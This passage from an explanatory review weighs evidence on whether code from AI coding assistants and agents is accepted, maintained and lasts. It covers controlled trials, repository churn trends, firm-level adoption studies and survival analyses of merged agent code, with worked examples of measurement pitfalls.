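| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result alone proves a speedup. METR nonetheless thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in its first trial. It is very unsure how large the gain was, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the cases where people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

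Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on a second task while an agent handled the first, and then struggled to say how long either had taken. METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and designs that assign each person to use AI for all tasks or none.

The second trial also raises doubts about treating time as the only result. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. A shorter time could therefore reflect less thorough work, or it could understate the benefit if AI let people do more. METR's update revises the speed estimate but contains no acceptance rates, so it can't show whether acceptance predicts anything.

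METR still treats self-reports with caution. In a survey by METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

### Trials that measured quality

The early trials concentrated on speed. In the best-known one, from 2023, 95 freelance programmers were asked to write a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished about 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was unlike most software development and probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. The researchers checked quality with automatic tests, which the programmers could see as they worked. Passing the tests showed that the server met the stated requirements,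 but the researchers did not track the code after that.

GitHub and the consultancy Accenture later ran a randomized trial that gave only one group of Accenture's developers access to Copilot. According to DevClass's *GitHub research reports high Copilot satisfaction from enterprise devs* (2024), developers with Copilot submitted 8.69% more pull requests and had a 15% higher merge rate.

A higher merge rate is better evidence than a higher acceptance rate because a merge covers a complete change, but a merge is still a form of approval. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI may lead developers to split the same work into smaller pull requests. That would raise the number of pull requests, and it could also raise the merge rate if reviewers find small changes easier to approve.

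An automatic build assembles a program and often runs its tests, so a failure can reveal a fault without relying on anyone's opinion. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomized experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Build success was its only measure related to code quality, according to *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). Accenture developers with Copilot had a significantly lower build success rate, but the combined results from the three companies showed no difference.

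The build success rate may be lower because developers ran builds earlier and more often, then fixed the failures before merging, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean that worse code reached the project. But reviewers can approve more changes while a larger share of builds fail, so a company that tracked only one of these measures could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The numbers from both experiments are for versions of Copilot from before 2025.

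In 2024, GitHub published a trial designed to measure code quality directly. GitHub recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and received valid work from 202 of them, 104 with Copilot and 98 without. They wrote part of a web server for fictional restaurant reviews, and GitHub ran ten automatic tests on their code. Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten.

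In the second stage, 25 developers whose own code had passed every test reviewed submissions without knowing which ones involved Copilot. They found an average of 4.63 "code errors" per submission with Copilot and 5.35 without. They also rated the Copilot code 2.47% to 4.16% higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness, and were 5% more likely to approve it.

GitHub used "errors" to mean problems that make code harder to understand, such as unclear names, long lines and missing documentation, and explicitly excluded faults that stop the code from working. A reviewer could therefore mark a submission as free of errors even if it gave wrong answers. The ten tests are the trial's only direct evidence of whether the code worked.

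Computing's *Does GitHub's Copilot AI really "improve code quality"?* reports broader criticisms from Dan Cîmpianu, a developer in Romania. He argued that the assignment was too simple and probably well covered by the model's training data, and that the reviews were not rigorous enough. GitHub reports 1,293 reviews and at least ten reviewers per submission. That many reviews would cover at most 129 of the 202 submissions, and GitHub's account does not explain the shortfall. GitHub also corrected its test results after finding an invalid submission, but the corrected results were still statistically significant.

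The result on the ten tests is encouraging for a small, familiar task. The ratings are much weaker evidence about maintenance, because the reviewers judged how easy the code would be to change but did not have to change it. GitHub also did not relate either result to how many suggestions each developer had accepted.

GitHub's *Quality is key* also reports that the Copilot group both wrote and deleted more code. GitHub theorizes that Copilot gave developers more time and confidence to improve their work. The developers may also have been removing bad suggestions they had accepted too quickly. A log linking each deletion to an earlier acceptance could help separate the two explanations.

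### Handing the code to another developer

Borg and colleagues came closer to testing maintenance by having other developers extend the code. In late 2024 and early 2025, 151 people completed the experiment, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. The researchers kept the 76 solutions that passed acceptance tests, 39 written with AI and 37 without.

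In the second phase, 75 new developers were each randomly assigned one of these solutions, from either the AI group or the other group, and added another feature without using AI. If AI had made the code harder to understand or change, these developers should have taken longer or produced worse results when working on code from the AI group.

The researchers measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that is lower when code contains patterns known to make it hard to work with, such as deeply nested logic. They also measured test coverage, the share of lines that the automated tests run.

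| Result after the second phase | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to add the feature | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The estimated time difference is substantial, but its confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A separate analysis suggested that code from habitual AI users scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, by about 0.1 points.

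These results count against the idea that AI code is generally much harder to maintain, but they don't rule out smaller effects. The researchers had planned for 128 developers in the second phase but got 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

The researchers also did not randomly assign AI use in the first phase. They assigned AI to people who already preferred it, partly because such people might have used it anyway if told not to. The AI group contained more Java beginners and fewer advanced developers. The groups in the main comparison therefore differed somewhat in their members as well as in whether they used AI. The researchers adjusted for Java skill in their additional analysis, but other differences may remain.

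The details of the code give some reason for caution. In the first phase, 23% of the AI solutions introduced new duplication, compared with 11% of the other solutions. In the second phase, 55% of developers who received AI code made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% in the other group. Developers who received AI code also simplified complex functions more often, and the overall CodeHealth score does not show these opposing changes.

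Adding a large amount of tidy code can also raise a whole project's CodeHealth score, because the score is an average weighted by file size. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library, and got the second-highest score in the first phase. Another developer might still have to read and maintain much of what was added. Borg, the lead researcher, works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, although the study also used measures that did not depend on it.

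The second developers each made only one change, which took a median of two to three hours, and did not maintain the code through months of new requirements. The tools also predate the widespread use of coding agents, and none of the first-phase participants had an agent do the entire task. The experiment tests how AI-assisted development affects the next developer. Borg and colleagues recorded which assistants people used and roughly how often, but not which suggestions they accepted.

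### What random assignment can settle

Longer experiments would help, but they are rare. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reviews 45 studies of AI assistants and productivity. Twelve used experiments, and only six studies of any kind were long-term.

A well-run randomized trial can establish whether giving developers a tool makes them faster or improves their code, at least for the people and tasks involved. The result reflects both the suggestions they accepted and the time they spent on those they rejected. Developers choose which suggestions to accept, so a comparison between accepted and rejected suggestions is not randomized. For example, they may accept more suggestions on easy tasks that would have gone well anyway.

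Suppose a developer sees 100 suggestions and accepts 40. Each accepted suggestion saves a minute, but reading and rejecting each of the other 60 takes 45 seconds. The developer saves 40 minutes and loses 45, so using the tool takes five minutes longer overall, even though every accepted suggestion was good.

The second developer spends ten seconds on each bad suggestion they reject, or ten minutes in total. Of the 40 suggestions they accept, 30 save three minutes each and ten contain faults that take five minutes each to repair. Overall, the tool saves this developer 30 minutes despite the faults. Both developers have an acceptance rate of 40%, but a trial could detect the first developer's loss and the second's gain.

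RealHumanEval goes further than the other trials by comparing acceptance with results across models. But it assigned people to models, so its results don't show whether a particular accepted suggestion helped. Researchers could test this by randomly showing or withholding individual suggestions and then following the resulting code for weeks, but none of these trials did.

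## Code quality trends in repositories and companies that adopted AI tools

Most of the trials followed code for a few hours or days, but a project's Git history can cover years of ordinary work. Researchers have used these histories and companies' internal records to check whether code gets worse after developers start using AI. These studies are much larger than the trials, but nobody assigned the tools at random. Developers and companies that chose AI differed from those that did not, and other things changed during adoption.

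### GitClear's early reports

GitClear sells software that measures developers' work, so it has a lot of code to study and a commercial reason to tell managers that code needs monitoring. Its software sorts changed lines by type, such as new lines and lines moved or copied from elsewhere in the project.

The company's 2024 report, *Coding on Copilot*, measured two-week churn at 3.3% in 2020 and 5.5% in 2023, a rise of about two-thirds. It also projected 7.1% for 2024, which people have often repeated as a measured result. Claims based on this report that churn more than doubled after 2020 rely on that projection.

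In its next report, published in January 2025, GitClear (2025) looked for duplication in 211 million changed lines from five years of work, some of it at Microsoft and Google. According to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, moved code fell from 25% of changed lines in 2021 to less than 10% by the end of the period. Copied code, which had started at 8%, exceeded moved code for the first time. Developers often move code when they tidy a project, so that several parts can share the same code. GitClear blamed the shift on AI assistants that only add code.

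Because these figures are shares of a total, the moved share can fall even if developers reorganize as much code as before. If 25 of every 100 changed lines are moved lines, and developers then add 150 new lines, the moved share drops from 25% to 10%. The volume of changed code would have to grow enormously to explain the whole fall this way. A separate GitClear analysis found that median developer productivity rose only 9% between 2022 and 2025. Productivity and line counts are different measures, but some of the decline in moved code is probably real.

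The bigger weakness is that neither report identified which lines AI had written. GitClear compared one year with another, and AI was only one of many things that changed in software companies over that time. William Harding, the company's chief executive, later described all of this early work as long-term correlation. GitClear was less careful in its suggested framings for the 2025 report, where it warned careless teams that "your AI assistant will begin generating churn and defects", although it had measured trends in churn and duplication, not defects. To test whether AI code is more disposable, researchers have to follow individual lines, as some have since done.

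### Churn among heavy AI users

GitClear's next analysis was better because it used records of who was using AI. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, combined commercial teams' code histories with usage data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The data covered 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) between September and December 2025, which Harding grouped by how much the developer had used AI that week. The group with the heaviest use, the "power users", was a small sample.

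The main measure of output was Diff Delta, GitClear's own score for how much lasting, substantial change a developer makes to the code.

| Per week | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Diff Delta in test code | 37 | 147 | 540 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Lines churned | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Minutes colleagues spent reviewing | 133 | 416 | 482 |

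Harding reports that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users and about 9 times as much churn, although the churn figure is for regular users. People who write more code have more to rewrite, so churn should be measured relative to output. By that measure, regular users churned about 2.3 times as much as non-users, and power users about 1.4 times as much. The lower rate among power users suggests that AI use itself doesn't drive churn, although there were too few of them to be sure.

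Harding does not believe AI caused most of the gap in output. Senior engineers often adopt new tools early, and they tend to work across more of the project. Startups also adopt early, and the median startup developer in GitClear's data produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. Developers also probably use AI more in weeks when they have few meetings and a lot to build.

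To reduce these differences, Harding compared each developer's output with their own output in the same week of 2024. Regular AI users' output had risen by about 25%, although it was 4.2 times that of non-users. The 25% may be too high, because GitClear selected weeks of heavy AI use, which may have been unusually busy, and compared each with the same week a year earlier, however busy that week was. It may also be too low for developers already using AI in 2024.

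The 25% figure covers commits and Diff Delta but not churn, so the ninefold difference in churn is still a comparison between different people. Startups change their plans often, which forces developers to rewrite sound code. Harding suggests that experienced developers may also be polishing AI drafts before review, in which case churn would be a sign of careful work. Harding lists the relationship between churn and defects as a question for future research.

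Commit habits could add to the difference. If a developer drafts 100 lines and rewrites 30 of them before committing, Git records no churn, but if the developer commits both the draft and the rewrite, Git records 30 churned lines for the same work. Regular AI users made about five times as many commits as non-users, so Git probably recorded more of their drafts.

GitClear has since published a less favorable estimate of the benefits. Addy Osmani of Google, who reviewed a draft of the January analysis, describes the estimate in *Agentic Code Review* as roughly four times the code for about 12% more delivered value. He adds that Harding attributes some of that 12% to stronger developers using AI.

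### Comparing adopters with similar projects

A comparison over time needs a group that did not adopt AI. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after coding agents arrived. Code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so the change is not evidence of complacency about AI. The largest change that Awan could link to agents was a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions. Testing also improved slightly.

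Standards for approving code can evidently change for reasons unrelated to the tool, so an assistant's merge rate might rise even if its code stayed the same.

Awan used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among adopters. If warnings about possible faults rise from 100 to 150 in projects that adopt a tool, and from 100 to 120 in similar projects that do not, the estimated effect is 50 minus 20, or 30 extra warnings. The estimate is only right if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

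*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Cursor. The paper starts from the observation that a high acceptance rate does not show what happens to a project over several months. An earlier study found that projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, but it did not measure the longer-term effect on those projects.

Cursor lets developers store instructions for the AI in a configuration file inside the project. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub for these files and used the date of the first one as the date of adoption. To exclude toy examples, they kept only projects that at least ten GitHub users had bookmarked, which left 806 repositories. Most had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. For comparison, they chose 1,380 repositories that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language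 and similar activity and growth beforehand.

The projects adopted Cursor at different times, so the researchers estimated what each would have looked like without it. They fitted a statistical model using only months before adoption and repositories that never adopted. The model predicted each monthly result from the repository's usual level, the trend across all repositories that month, and details such as the project's size and number of contributors. The effect of Cursor is then

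effect = actual result − predicted result without Cursor

averaged over all the months after adoption. The researchers worked with logarithms, which they converted into percentages. The ranges below follow from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
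| Duplicated share of lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

The increase in speed was large but brief. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, and commits rose by 55.4%. Commits were still up 14.5% in the second month. Neither measure showed a significant gain after that, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

The warnings came from SonarQube, which scans code for likely problems without running it. SonarQube also scored complexity, or how hard the code is for a person to follow. Both measures are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as it grows. When He and colleagues used a second model to separate the effect of growth, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. Projects had accumulated more warnings largely because they had more code. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable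 projects, which is better evidence that the code itself had changed.

The duplication result only weakly supports GitClear's theory. The estimated increase was small enough to be due to chance, although SonarQube could have missed short copies because it usually ignores those under ten statements or 100 tokens.

The reason the speed gain faded is less clear. More complex code or more warnings in one month predicted fewer added lines in the next. But the researchers calculate that complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel Cursor's initial boost. They think many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped. Their data fit this explanation, since the speed gain continued in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration file. The code developers wrote during their early use of Cursor would stay in the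 project after they stopped using it.

A configuration file shows only that someone set up Cursor, so the rest of the team may not have used it. The changes in quality were larger in projects where the people who had edited the file wrote at least 80% of the commits, which supports the conclusion that Cursor caused the changes. Nearly half of the adopting projects may also have used other AI tools, and some of the comparison projects probably did too. The estimates therefore measure the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already used.

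These were also mostly small open-source projects (the median had three contributors) using models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to companies that require code review or to current agents. The researchers did not count defects or reverts. A complicated function may work well, although the next developer will probably take longer to understand it.

### Companies that adopted coding agents

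Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied organizations that used Cursor's agent in 2025. These organizations merged 39% more pull requests after the agent was introduced, according to the website Plushcap's summary of Cursor's own blog post about the research. The increase doesn't show whether the merged work lasted.

Sarkar found that developers' acceptance rate for agent-written code was about 6% higher for each additional standard deviation of experience (a measure of how widely developers differ in experience). Dohmke and colleagues had found the opposite for Copilot's suggestions, where the most active developers accepted the fewest.

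The difference may arise because an agent, unlike Copilot's inline suggestions, works from instructions, and experienced developers may give better ones. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan with the agent before asking for code for each additional standard deviation of experience. Those who planned first also accepted more. LeadDev reports that developers asked the agent to write code in nearly two-thirds of opening messages, while in others they asked it to explain errors or draw up a plan.

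An agent's acceptance rate therefore depends partly on the quality of the request. Experienced developers may also be better at recognizing good code, or more confident and so less inclined to check it. All three would raise the acceptance rate, but only better requests and better judgment would improve the code added to the project.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a much larger study, uses records from both before and after code reached reviewers. The data came from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics about engineering teams. The study's August version covers about 300 million events, including commits, calendar entries and task-tracking items, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, often because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared firms that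 had adopted AI with those that had not yet adopted it or never did.

The study used "resolved issues", tasks that a team has finished and put into use, as a measure of software output. Earlier AI assistants raised the number of commits by 9%, but their effects on other measures of coding were not statistically significant. Agents had larger effects. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the November revision, which has a different sample and extends to August 2026.

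| After firms adopted agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% until merged | +56.1% until approved |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The review figures for August come from an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). In both versions of Chen and Stratton's study, firms wrote far more code than they turned into finished work. The estimate for finished work is unsettled, because in August they ruled out an increase of more than 12%, but three months later their best estimate was above that limit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers, reports a similar gap. It found that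 AI tools cumulatively increased commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

The share of pull requests sent back for changes nearly doubled, which is the most relevant result for acceptance. Developers normally submit a pull request only after deciding that the agent's work is good enough to show to colleagues, so their approval had become a worse predictor of whether reviewers would approve it too. Larger submissions may explain part of the increase, since Jellyfish has found that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average. Reviewers may also have become stricter because they distrusted AI.

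Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November version, and the estimate was slightly negative. This result does not measure the quality of the agents' code alone, because the firms had also changed how they checked it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The extra review could have removed faults that would otherwise have reached customers, so bug reports might have risen without it.

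Woodruff had argued that teams using AI were shipping more faults, but accepted that the study contradicted this. Woodruff still has reservations, because firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. The study also has no records of serious failures, and Woodruff considers bug reports a poor substitute. In one of the study's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-written commits.

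### Surveys and vendors' reports

The annual survey reports from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, are among the most quoted evidence about AI and software quality. In the 2025 edition, as GitClear summarizes it, greater AI use went with more instability in software delivery, meaning that releases failed or needed unplanned repairs more often. The estimated effect was 0.10, second only to the 0.17 for people feeling more effective as individuals.

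This fits the gap METR found between how productive people feel and what they achieve. However, the respondents described their own teams from memory, and teams with unstable software may have turned to AI because they were already struggling to keep up. The survey also can't show whether a failed release was caused by code accepted from an assistant.

Faros AI, which sells analytics for developers, used data from 22,000 developers to compare each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that the median time in review was 441.5% longer in the period of highest use, and that pull requests merged without any review increased by 31.3%.

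Faros AI found longer reviews, as Chen and Stratton did, but its increase is many times larger. Faros AI compared organizations only with themselves, so its estimate includes everything else that changed between the two periods. Awan's comparison group shows how misleading that can be. The rise in unreviewed merges is also hard to interpret without the total number of merges. Philipp Dubach cites data in which teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests. If merges had risen that much at Faros AI's customers, a 31.3% increase in unreviewed merges would mean that their share of all merges had fallen by about a third.

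This kind of evidence may become harder to collect. Some projects have stopped accepting pull requests, and some new tools let developers review changes inside a conversation with an agent. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that a pull request then carries no record of the review, if there is a pull request at all. Researchers who relied on the remaining pull requests would be studying an increasingly unusual set of projects.

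### From a trend to an accepted suggestion

Even a reliable trend for a whole project doesn't show how the AI's lines performed. Suppose a company's developers write 100,000 lines in a year without AI. Of these, 20,000 are for a new product whose design keeps changing, and 10% of them churn within two weeks. The other 80,000 are for an established product, and 2% of them churn.

The next year the company expands the new product and starts using AI. The company now produces 160,000 lines of code, split equally between the two products and between people and AI. The churn rate for each product stays the same, whether people or AI write the code.

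| | Year 1, people | Year 2, people | Year 2, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product: lines | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| New product: churned (10%) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Established product: lines | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Established product: churned (2%) | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Overall churn rate | 3.6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The company's churn rate rises from 3.6% to 6.0%, and the number of churned lines from 3,600 to 9,600, only because more of the work is on an unsettled product. The AI's lines churn no more than those that people write, but a report that compared the two years would show churn rising sharply after the company adopted AI. If AI made it cheap enough to start the unsettled product, it did contribute to the increase.

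A steady trend can be just as misleading. Suppose that in the second year the company instead writes 100,000 lines, 40,000 of them with AI. The AI's lines churn at 6% and the other 60,000 at 2%, perhaps because developers gave the AI all the experimental work. That makes 2,400 churned AI lines and 1,200 others, so the overall rate is still 3.6%, although the AI's lines churned at three times the rate of the others.

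A comparison group would help in the first case if similar companies had also expanded new products at the same time, but not in the second, where the total has not changed.

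## How long merged AI code lasts before it is changed

Several research groups have tracked the lines an AI tool wrote, because a project's totals can obscure what happens to them. They start when someone merges a pull request and record when, if ever, a later commit changes the lines it added. Merging is a form of acceptance, so this work comes closer than any project-wide trend to testing whether accepted code lasts. It covers coding agents rather than inline suggestions because agents often leave a trace in a project's history, such as a branch name or a bot account, and accepted suggestions usually don't.

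### From the merge to the first change

Researchers can trace when a merged line first changes by running Git's blame command in reverse from the merge. This finds the last commit in which the line still exists, and they count the next commit to touch the file as the line's first change. As with churn, that change may not be a fix.

Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends. If a project merged a line in July and the line was intact when the study ended in December, it lasted at least five months, but its full lifespan is unknown. Leaving out such lines would underestimate how long code lasts, and treating them as permanent would overestimate it. Survival analysis, which is common in medical research, avoids both errors by counting each line only for as long as the researchers could observe it.

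A survival curve plots the share of lines still unchanged over time after the merge. A hazard ratio compares two groups' chances of change at a given moment, counting only lines that have lasted until then. Suppose that each week, 10% of the human-written lines that are still unchanged get changed, against 8% of an agent's. After two weeks, 81% of the human-written lines are unchanged (0.9 × 0.9) and about 85% of the agent's (0.92 × 0.92). The hazard ratio is about 0.8 (8% ÷ 10%), so the agent's lines tend to last longer.

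The example also includes a quiet project, where the weekly rates are 2.5% for people and 2% for the agent. The ratio is again 0.8, but the agent writes most of its code in the busy project and people write most of theirs in the quiet one.

| Lines changed in the first week | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Busy project | 20 of 200 (10%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| Quiet project | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
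| Both projects | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) |

The agent's lines are 20% less likely than human lines to change within each project, but they look 70% more likely to change when the projects are combined. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing an agent's lines only with human lines in the same repository.

### 648,959 lines from 215 projects

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested whether agent code is "disposable", an idea taken from GitClear's report of rising two-week churn. The study tracked 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, and every repository had pull requests from both agents and people. All the code was merged before August 2025 and tracked to the end of that year, so every line had at least five months of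 follow-up.

AIDev attributes a pull request to an agent from signals such as the branch name, which do not prove who wrote each line, so the researchers checked a random sample by hand. The agent had made substantive changes in 87.3% of the sampled pull requests that belonged to the study. The researchers later estimated that 5.5% of the pull requests classed as human showed signs of AI use that AIDev had missed. Both kinds of error would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are. Excluding the agent pull requests that turned out to be human work barely changed the main result.

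To estimate the hazard ratio, Rahman and colleagues used a Cox model, the standard tool for this purpose, with a separate baseline for each repository:

hazard in repository r = baseline hazard of r × exp(β₁ × agent + β₂ × log(1 + lines added) + β₃ × log(1 + files changed))

Here "agent" is 1 for lines an agent wrote and 0 for lines a person wrote, and the hazard ratio is e^β₁. The other two terms adjust for the size of the pull request.

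They also split the agents into two groups. They called Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code supervised, because a developer usually starts each task and reviews the result. Devin, made by Cognition, was in the other group and takes whole tasks from a team. The split reflects how vendors offered these products in 2025, and the data don't record how closely anyone supervised each pull request.

| Compared with human code | Hazard ratio, each pull request counted once (95% interval) | Hazard ratio, each line counted once (95% interval) |
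|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) |
| Supervised agents | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) | 1.06 (0.65 to 1.71) |

When each pull request counted once, lines of code written by AI agents were 17% less likely to change at any given moment than lines written by people. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of the agents' lines had changed, compared with 34.5% of people's. The whole difference came from the supervised agents, mainly Copilot and Codex, which supplied 980 of that group's 1,055 pull requests.

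When each line counted once, none of the differences was statistically significant. A few very large pull requests dominate that calculation. One human pull request added more than 34,000 lines, and one Devin pull request contained 41.6% of all Devin's lines. Both methods are useful, since counting each pull request once describes a typical contribution and counting lines describes the bulk of the code. For the supervised agents, the estimate hardly changed (0.76 and 0.80) but became much less certain.

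The early results are the most relevant to the claim that agent code is disposable. Within 14 days of the merge, 8.3% of lines written by supervised agents had changed, compared with 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of people's. For all agents together, the hazard ratio relative to people's code was 1.01 in those two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 after that. Agents' code did not churn unusually fast, but its apparent advantage depends on results from months after the merge.

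Those later months are also the hardest to compare. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for supervised agents' pull requests and 9 April for those from people and Devin, so the later follow-up covers different parts of the year. Among pull requests from mid-May onwards, Devin's code also lasted longer than people's, with a hazard ratio of 0.61, although only 133 Devin pull requests remained. In a comparison restricted to pull requests from the same repository and month, the hazard ratio for supervised agents was 0.96 (interval 0.74 to 1.24). This estimate is imprecise because few repositories had pull requests from both supervised agents and people in the same month, but timing could account for much of the difference.

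The location of the code also explains some of the difference. Test files contained 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines and 24.1% of people's, and test code tends to stay unchanged for longer. Adjusting for this and for each file's recent history raised the ratio for all agents from 0.83 to 0.88. The type of task made little difference. The ratio for supervised agents was 0.77 when comparing tasks of the same type, such as fixes or features, in the same repository. The researchers could not measure the tasks' difficulty, and agents may have received the easier ones.

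### Studies with shorter windows

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. They sampled 1,560 commits from people and the same number from each of five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules), all from merged pull requests opened between June and August 2025. They checked the first commit with real content in each pull request after three days, one week and three weeks.

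After three days, nearly half of human commits still had every line they had added. The share was lower for every agent and stayed lower at each later check. The differences were small, ranging from −0.05 to −0.14 on a scale where 0 means no difference and −1 means that human commits always did better. Agents' commits also had higher churn, but it barely rose after the third day, so most of the rework seems to have happened by then.

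A commit fails this test if a single line changes, so large commits are more likely to fail. The median Claude Code pull request in the data changed 376 lines, and the median human one changed about 60. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Codex's pull requests were about as small as people's. The three-week period also starts at the commit instead of the merge, so the test may count revisions that reviewers asked for before they accepted the code.

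Popescu and colleagues did not compare code within the same repository either. About 75% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories that no GitHub user had bookmarked, compared with 40.5% of those written by people. The researchers sampled commits by repository popularity to reduce this imbalance, but two equally popular projects can still change their code at very different rates.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used a 90-day window and found that no agent's code needed more follow-up work per line than people's. The data covered 26,283 merged pull requests, also from AIDev. For each one, Kraishan found the file it had changed most and calculated

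churn = 100 × later commits to that file ÷ lines changed by the pull request

Claude Code had by far the lowest median churn score, 0.5 against 5.3 for people. Most of that gap comes from dividing the number of later commits by the number of lines changed. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and people's changed 52, so the same number of later commits would give Claude Code a score almost ten times lower. The difference between the two in the raw number of later commits was negligible. Copilot had somewhat fewer later commits than people even before the adjustment for size.

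This measure also counts any commit to the file, even if it doesn't change the agent's lines. Kraishan took human pull requests only from repositories that agents also worked in, but 71% of the agents' pull requests came from other repositories.

Kraishan found clearer differences between the agents in revert rates. Within 90 days, projects reverted 6.1% of merged pull requests from Codex, 11.5% from people and 14.5% from Devin, although Devin's churn was about the same as people's. A pull request counted as reverted if a later commit to the same file had a revert message, so the figures may include some reverts of other changes.

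By autumn 2026, researchers had reported both that agent code changes sooner than human code and that it changes later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) reported that it changes at a similar rate but needs more repairs.

### One set of code, 88 analyses

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues reexamined the code from their first study to find out how much of this disagreement came from the methods. They identified nine choices every such study has to make. Five concern the data: how to follow a line, which files to leave out, whether to count lines, blocks or pull requests, what counts as a change, and how long to keep watching. Two concern the comparison: whether to compare code within repositories and how to calculate the uncertainty. The last two are how to judge why a change was made and how to identify who made it.

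The researchers ran 88 analyses of the same code by combining the main options for tracking, files, units, definitions and comparisons. Half were for the supervised agents and half for Devin. The table shows the results with uncertainty calculated by repository, the method the researchers prefer.

| Agents and comparison | Lasted longer than human code | No significant difference | Changed sooner |
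|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all repositories together | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised, within repositories | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, all repositories together | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The result for the supervised agents held up fairly well. In 42 of the 44 analyses the estimated hazard ratio was below 1, though often not significantly. The analyses all reuse the same lines, so the favorable results are far from independent. To allow for this, the researchers randomly shuffled the pull request labels 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. Shuffled labels rarely produced as many favorable results (p = 0.008).

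Copilot accounted for most of this difference. Its lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories, while the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included no difference. The simplest comparison within repositories, which counts every line once and any edit as a change, gave a ratio of 0.81 for the supervised agents as a group, which was not statistically significant.

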